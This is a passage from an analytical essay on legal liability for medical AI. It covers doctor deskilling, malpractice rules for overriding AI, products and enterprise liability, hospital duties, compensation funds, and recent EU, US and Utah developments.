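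Gaps this large make the premise of the 2019 article look much less speculative, but they don't yet establish a legal standard for any specialty. Malpractice law compares a doctor with competent colleagues in her own field, and a generalist facing a rare disease would often refer the patient to a specialist. Tests on simulated patients also can't measure whether a better diagnosis leads to better health.

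### Losing the doctors who check the machine

If AI alone becomes better than doctors, Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to phase out the doctors who check it. At first a hospital pays for both the AI and these doctors. To save money, it then gives each remaining doctor more cases to review, until she can catch only obvious mistakes, though she is still liable for the others. Finally, the hospital or its insurer decides that she adds nothing. Cost alone could produce this result, they note, even if malpractice law did not encourage it.

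Young doctors would then avoid the specialty, and medical schools would stop teaching it. The article repeats the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it also cites a 2017–18 count in which the share of American applicants choosing diagnostic radiology was the highest since 2010.

The loss of experts matters because AI systems learn from them. Developers typically need thousands of scans labeled by radiologists to train a tumor detector. If a company invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist can probably read the new images with little trouble, but the AI needs a new set of labeled ones. With skin cancer, developers could photograph each patient with both the old and the new camera and use the old AI's labels for the new pictures. Doing the same with CT scans would expose many patients to extra radiation. If few radiologists remain, there may be nobody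 to label the images instead.

Froomkin and colleagues worry more about AI that also chooses treatments. If it always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, hospitals collect no new evidence on whether radiation would have worked better. The system's choices then determine what it can learn, and a mistake may look like success because there is nothing to compare it with. They argue that doctors could no longer be confident that such a system was still good or improving, though they do not claim that it must get worse.

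This danger seems real for treatment but smaller for cancer screening. The Swedish researchers counted cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram, so they could identify errors without relying on anyone's opinion of the original image. Hospitals could use such outcomes to train and test AI, though the outcomes may take years to appear. Clinical trials can also compare treatments that an AI would not have chosen.

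Doctors may begin to lose skills within months of adopting AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without it. Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the months afterward, the rate was 22.4 percent. The study was not randomized, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop. But if using AI wore down the skills of doctors who were still doing the job, a rule that merely keeps doctors involved will not necessarily preserve their ability to work without it.

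### Two ways to keep a doctor involved

Froomkin and colleagues consider several remedies, including a tax on medical AI to fund a small corps of expert radiologists. They reject a broad exemption for doctors who don't use AI, because patients would lose the benefit of better diagnosis. The two legal rules they take most seriously both require a doctor to consult the AI once it is the standard of care.

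The first is a narrow exception to malpractice law. A doctor who overrides the AI is liable only if she was grossly negligent, which requires far more carelessness than an ordinary mistake does. She is still liable if she fails to override it when she should have. Under the second, which they prefer, the standard of care is AI plus meaningful review by a physician. Overriding the AI is not automatically a breach, but the doctor must be able to defend her decision under the ordinary rules of negligence.

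Another invented example shows why the difference matters. An AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A doctor reviews all the cases and overrides the AI 60 times, correcting 20 errors but creating 40 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 70. Developers can use the 20 corrections to improve the system, but 20 more patients receive a wrong diagnosis.

Now suppose she has to defend her overrides under ordinary negligence law and makes only 20, of which 14 are right. Errors fall to 42, but developers get only 14 corrections. Her patients benefit whenever more than half of her overrides are right, but how much the developers learn depends only on how many are right. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct, so it becomes harder both to help patients and to give developers corrections.

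The authors prefer the second rule largely because the first protects too many bad overrides. That is a sound reason, but their rule still allows doctors to defer to the AI too often. They had warned that a doctor takes a "terrible malpractice risk" when she overrides a machine with a better record than hers, and the mock jurors were harsher on radiologists when the AI had found the abnormality, which suggests the same. A cautious doctor could formally satisfy the rule by reviewing every case and agreeing with the AI every time. The authors accept in their conclusion that the law may need some further adjustment so that doctors are not too afraid to disagree.

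Experiments have found doctors making both kinds of mistake. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could consult the AI model GPT-4 scored 76 percent, only slightly higher than the 74 percent scored by those who could not. GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. Some physicians may have rejected good advice or never asked for it in a useful way.

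Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the reverse. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and for half the physicians they planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. All the physicians had taken a course on using AI, yet those given the altered advice averaged about 73 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for the others. Neither experiment involved real patients or the threat of a lawsuit, so neither can show which liability rule would lead physicians to make better decisions about when to override AI.

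They do show that having a doctor look at the AI's answer is a weak safeguard by itself. Much depends on what "meaningful" review requires, which Froomkin and colleagues would leave courts to decide case by case. A court could ask whether the radiologist formed her own opinion before she saw the AI's, and how long she spent on the scan. But a radiologist who has hundreds of scans to review in a day may have little choice about either, because her hospital sets the workload.

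## Should hospitals or developers pay instead of doctors?

The hospital that sets a radiologist's workload usually also chooses her AI system, and a company she has never dealt with decides how to train it. Suppose the system missed the tumor on the woman's mammogram because the company had used too few scans of young women, or because the hospital had never tested it on images from its own machines. The radiologist could not have corrected either mistake, but she is the easiest person to sue. The remedies Schweikart surveys would mostly move the cost to developers, whereas Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would move it to hospitals.

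### Suing the developer under present law

Under products liability, a company that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if it was careful. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. But American courts have mostly treated health care software as a service, which these rules don't cover, because the software only gives advice and the doctor decides what to do with it.

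Jessica Allain, whom Schweikart cites, wrote that an AI system resembles a textbook, which nobody regulates as a medical device, but that its recommendations also affect patients directly. The textbook comparison gets weaker as doctors leave more of the decision to the system. The law firm Hogan Lovells suggests in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* that marketing a tool as an adjunct to medical judgment could reduce the risk of litigation, which gives developers a reason to keep stressing the doctor's role.

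Even a court that accepts software as a product may apply a test that is hard for an injured patient to meet. Sullivan and Schweikart quote the 1998 restatement on products liability, under which the design of a drug or device is defective only if reasonable providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to "any class of patients". A mammogram system that works well on older women and badly on younger ones would not count as defective, since doctors could sensibly use it on the older ones. Nebraska's supreme court rejected this test in 2000.

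Price, Gerke and Cohen give the example of a Black cancer patient who gets the wrong dose because the developer trained its model mainly on data from White patients. They think he might have a claim against the developer for failing to warn of this, and perhaps for the model's design, but expect him to struggle to win while courts treat software as a service rather than a product.

Sullivan and Schweikart describe a further obstacle, the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets the maker of a drug or device meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. The doctrine ordinarily affects only failure-to-warn claims. A patient can still sue over a faulty design, or because the company did not warn the physician properly, so Sullivan and Schweikart overstate the doctrine when they write that an injured patient "cannot sue a manufacturer directly". The overstatement comes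 from Allain, whom they quote. In 2021 Schweikart quoted Allain again, but next to a more accurate account by the lawyers Tobey and Cohen, who say the doctrine may protect a developer from failure-to-warn claims about risks it has disclosed to intermediaries. Tobey and Cohen also observe that a doctor is less of an intermediary if she only exchanges online messages with the patient after the prescription has been written.

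The last obstacle is preemption, in which federal law on medical devices displaces state injury claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue the manufacturer of a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court barred a patient's safety claims against the manufacturer of a catheter that had passed the agency's much stricter premarket approval. In 2024, Price, Gerke and Cohen found only three AI devices with premarket approval. Nearly all the others had the weaker clearance, so preemption protected very few developers.

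### Suing the machine

Under AI personhood, the woman would sue the AI system itself, and its compulsory insurance would pay. Schweikart cites Jason Chung, who compares medical AI with a medical student in its tasks, authority and supervision, and Mark Chinen, who points out that ships and corporations are already legal persons. Most of the idea comes from the law professor David Vladeck, who was writing about driverless cars. He expected courts to compare a driverless car with others of its kind instead of with a human driver.

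That comparison would ease the problem of opacity in the mammogram case. The woman's lawyer could run the image through competing systems to see whether most of them found the tumor, without having to explain how any of them worked.

But her compensation would come from the insurance. An AI system has no money, so a patient who won a verdict against it could collect only what its policy covered, and a legislature could require developers to buy that policy without making the system a legal person. Personhood could even leave patients worse off if companies used it to avoid paying claims that the system's insurance doesn't cover, as some owners do with a thinly funded corporation.

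It also doesn't settle who pays. Sullivan and Schweikart suggested that the AI's users, who would include hospitals, might fund the insurance. Two years later, Schweikart wrote that personhood puts most of the liability on developers. That is true only if developers pay the premiums. Allain, whom he cites on this point, would have the AI's owner pay them.

### Suing everyone who made it

Under common enterprise liability, the patient's claim would still be against companies. Vladeck first considered making the manufacturer of a driverless car pay without proof of fault, but doubted that it should bear the whole cost when another company's parts or code might have caused the crash. He proposed instead that the companies that worked towards a common end, "to design, program, and manufacture" the product, should be liable together. Applied to medical AI, this would let a patient collect the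 full amount from any of the companies, which could then dispute among themselves who should reimburse whom.

The idea extends an existing rule, which Schweikart illustrates with *FTC v. Tax Club*, a 2014 federal decision in which the court referred to "interrelated companies" within a group. Vladeck would drop the requirement that the companies function jointly. A business that sold a general-purpose component to the developer of a mammogram system could then be liable for all of a cancer patient's damages, so courts would need to limit which companies count as part of the enterprise.

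The two articles set that limit differently. In 2019, Sullivan and Schweikart wrote that all groups involved in "the use and implementation" of the AI should share responsibility, which would include the hospital and probably the radiologist. In 2021, Schweikart followed Vladeck more closely and described only the companies that make the product. He did not mention the change, though it affects whether the doctor pays. Benny Chan, a lawyer who wrote about clinical AI in 2022, expressly grouped physicians and hospitals with manufacturers in one enterprise that would be liable without fault. In 2025, Sundholm combined common enterprise liability with a more flexible system of FDA approval for opaque and adaptive AI.

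Schweikart describes legal personhood for AI and common enterprise liability without choosing between them. He also reports Bathaee's objection to liability without fault. Such liability is supposed to encourage precautions, but Bathaee argues that a company can't take them if it can't foresee what its system will do. Even if a company can't predict individual errors, though, it can test its system more widely before selling it, or stop selling it for use on patients for whom it performs badly.

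In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues on economic grounds that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries that arise from their AI systems, even when they are not at fault. He argues that they can avoid accidents most cheaply, while consumers have little reason to demand safer products because their health insurers do not charge them more for using risky ones. He also considers the remaining risk insurable, so companies can build the cost of coverage into their prices.

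In medicine, it is hard to say which injuries "arise" from AI. In a hypothetical example, radiologists working alone miss 200 of every 1,000 cancers, but only 40 of those misses are negligent. An AI system misses 100. If its makers had to pay for every miss, they would compensate 100 patients, while the radiologists would compensate only 40 despite missing twice as many cancers. That rule could keep the better system off the market unless it also covered doctors' non-negligent mistakes or counted only the cancers that a doctor would have caught.

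### What hospitals owe already

Under vicarious liability, a hospital pays for its employees' negligence. If the radiologist is an employee and was careless in trusting the AI, the woman can sue the hospital without any new legal theory. But many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and the ordinary rule does not cover them.

Schweikart asks whether a hospital could also be vicariously liable for the AI itself, as if the system were its employee. He says this depends on who controls the system. If a court found that the AI was fully autonomous or that its designers controlled it, holding the hospital vicariously liable would be "impossible".

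Price, Gerke and Cohen quote this passage and partly agree. They write that the employer's liability would fail without control, but that liability under apparent agency might still apply. Under that doctrine, a hospital can be liable for someone it presents to patients as acting on its behalf, if the patient relies on that. Control is not essential because the test is what the hospital led patients to believe. The Minnesota Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a hospital's independent contractors in a 2020 case, *Popovich v. Allina Health System*.

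They are right about apparent agency, but both sides face a more basic problem, which the three also acknowledge. Vicarious liability requires someone to have committed the original wrong, and an AI system cannot commit one while courts refuse to treat it as a person. Making it a person might not help, because Sullivan and Schweikart say the machine would then be a principal in its own right and no longer an agent. For now, the hospital's vicarious liability depends on whether the doctor or nurse who used the system committed a wrong.

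A hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness. Courts already expect hospitals to check doctors' competence before admitting them to the staff and periodically afterward. Price, Gerke and Cohen think patients might argue for a similar duty to check AI tools, but they doubt that courts will require hospitals to supervise each AI recommendation.

They also discuss *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a 1996 case about defective jaw implants. New Mexico's court of appeals refused to hold the hospital liable without fault for an implant the doctor had selected. It did not decide whether hospitals must investigate such products, but worried that they might only duplicate the FDA's work with far less data. That worry is weaker for AI, because its performance varies between hospitals and can only be measured at each one with local data.

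### Price and Cohen's answer

This variation is central to the argument for hospital enterprise liability. Price and Cohen call it "contextual bias" and argue that it hampers existing tort doctrines, as do the AI's complexity and opacity. They would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. A hospital chooses the AI, connects it to its records and can see what happens to its patients, so it is well placed to notice that the AI works badly there, which a developer that sells to hundreds of hospitals may never find out.

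Under the proposal, hospitals should be liable only if they have the information they need to adapt and monitor the AI. If developers keep that information secret, liability should pass to them. A developer could avoid this liability by disclosing, for example, which patients its training data came from. Courts would still have to decide how much disclosure is enough, and a small rural hospital may not be able to use what it receives. Price, Gerke and Cohen themselves write that hospitals will lack the expertise to evaluate the more opaque systems.

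Price and Cohen would still require the patient to prove negligence, which Vladeck would not. If the hospital had tested the system well and the radiologist reasonably trusted it, but it still missed the tumor, the woman would get nothing from the hospital under Price and Cohen's proposal. Under Vladeck's common enterprise liability, the system's makers would pay her.

Hospital enterprise liability seems to me the better way to deal with bad purchasing and poor monitoring, and patients would not have to work out which employee or contractor made the mistake. It does less for a patient who was injured even though everyone was careful.

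### When a hospital would refuse better AI

Price, Gerke and Cohen use an example to show that a party's share of liability is only part of what matters. Doctors, hospitals and developers are each liable for 50 of 150 injuries at first. Then a hospital adopts AI and becomes liable for the doctors' share too, because the doctors blame the system for errors they would once have been held responsible for.

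| | Total injuries | Doctors bear | Developers bear | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI cuts injuries by 60 percent | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| AI cuts injuries by 40 percent | 90 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

With the larger cut, the hospital bears ten fewer injuries than before. With the smaller one it bears ten more, although 60 patients have escaped harm, so it has a reason to refuse the AI. The hospital now bears two-thirds of whatever injuries remain. Two-thirds of 75 is 50, so it breaks even when injuries fall by exactly half and gains only if they fall further. (The example treats all injuries as equally expensive and ignores the price of the software.)

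The harm comes from the hospital's share rising because it adopted AI, not from hospital enterprise liability itself. If hospitals had to pay for every negligent injury, with or without AI, the hospital in the example would start out paying for all 150, assuming all were negligent, and would gain from even a small reduction. The rule therefore works better if it covers all negligent injuries at the hospital, not just those that involve AI.

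### Insurance and compensation funds

The parties can also move liability by contract. In *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, Maliha, Gerke, Cohen and a colleague (2021) offer what they call a toolbox, which includes insurance and indemnity. Indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. For example, the developer of a mammogram system could promise to reimburse a hospital if the system fails. In Penn LDI's *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Liability*, they note that health systems, large practices and developers have the lawyers to negotiate such terms, and suggest that state insurance regulators could draft model terms.

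A hospital with little bargaining power may end up with the opposite arrangement, as did the clinic that licensed HeartWise's software. But some companies accept liability to sell their products. Digital Diagnostics, whose AI system detects eye disease in people with diabetes, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries arising from the system. Price, Gerke and Cohen see this as a signal of quality, and add that insurers might keep a check on AI systems by refusing to cover bad ones.

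A more drastic option is to replace lawsuits with a fund. Penn LDI describes the federal program for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on each dose and largely exempts manufacturers from liability. Florida and Virginia have similar programs for certain brain injuries at birth, funded by levies on practitioners and hospitals. Maliha and his co-authors suggest that such a system could protect developers, or the users of radiology and pathology software.

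Sie reaches the same remedy from a different theory in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*. He argues that tort law exists to let people hold those who wronged them to account. If nobody breached a duty to the patient, she has suffered no tort, however badly she was hurt, and liability without fault distorts the law. He would instead compensate her from a fund modeled on the vaccine program.

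That answers the objection in principle, but the vaccine program would be hard to copy. Its administrators presume that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. A similar presumption wouldn't work for a missed cancer, because the patient already had the disease. Administrators would have to decide whether the AI should have found it, which is much of what the parties would have argued about in court. A flat levy would also charge a careless developer as much as a careful one, so the levy would need to vary with each system's record.

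### What lawmakers have done

European lawmakers have gone furthest towards making developers pay. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or causal link is likely. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable. This is close to Vladeck's common enterprise liability, except that a court must still find or presume a defect.

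The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue those at fault, for instance by letting courts presume a link between their fault and the AI's output. It abandoned the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Claims against European doctors and hospitals therefore still depend mostly on national law.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. This would remove the obstacle posed by treating AI as a service, without adopting either of the new models that Schweikart describes. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would give developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers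 publish specified information about how the AI works. Price and Cohen also tie a developer's liability to disclosure, but they would have the hospital pay once the developer has disclosed, while the RISE Act would leave the doctor exposed to liability.

California has a narrower rule, in force since January 2026, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The law does not make a hospital vicariously liable for an AI system, but it makes autonomy a much less useful defense than Schweikart feared.

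The closest thing to his insured machine is an AI system in Utah that has its own insurance but not legal personhood. State officials waived some legal requirements so that the system, made by the company Doctronic, could renew prescriptions. According to Fortune (2026), it carries a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself and handles about 190 common drugs. Doctors are to review the first 250 renewals in each drug category. After that, the AI would work alone, and the company would check a random tenth of its decisions.

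It is unclear what the policy would pay for. Liability insurance ordinarily covers what the policyholder legally owes, but Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. A court might refuse to enforce that disclaimer, as American courts often do with waivers that patients must accept to get medical care. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

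The question is not yet urgent. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked officials in March to halt the program. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill in July, but that the company expected to automate refills fully soon. When it does, no physician will review a refill before the patient gets it, so the company will find it hard to invoke the learned intermediary doctrine.
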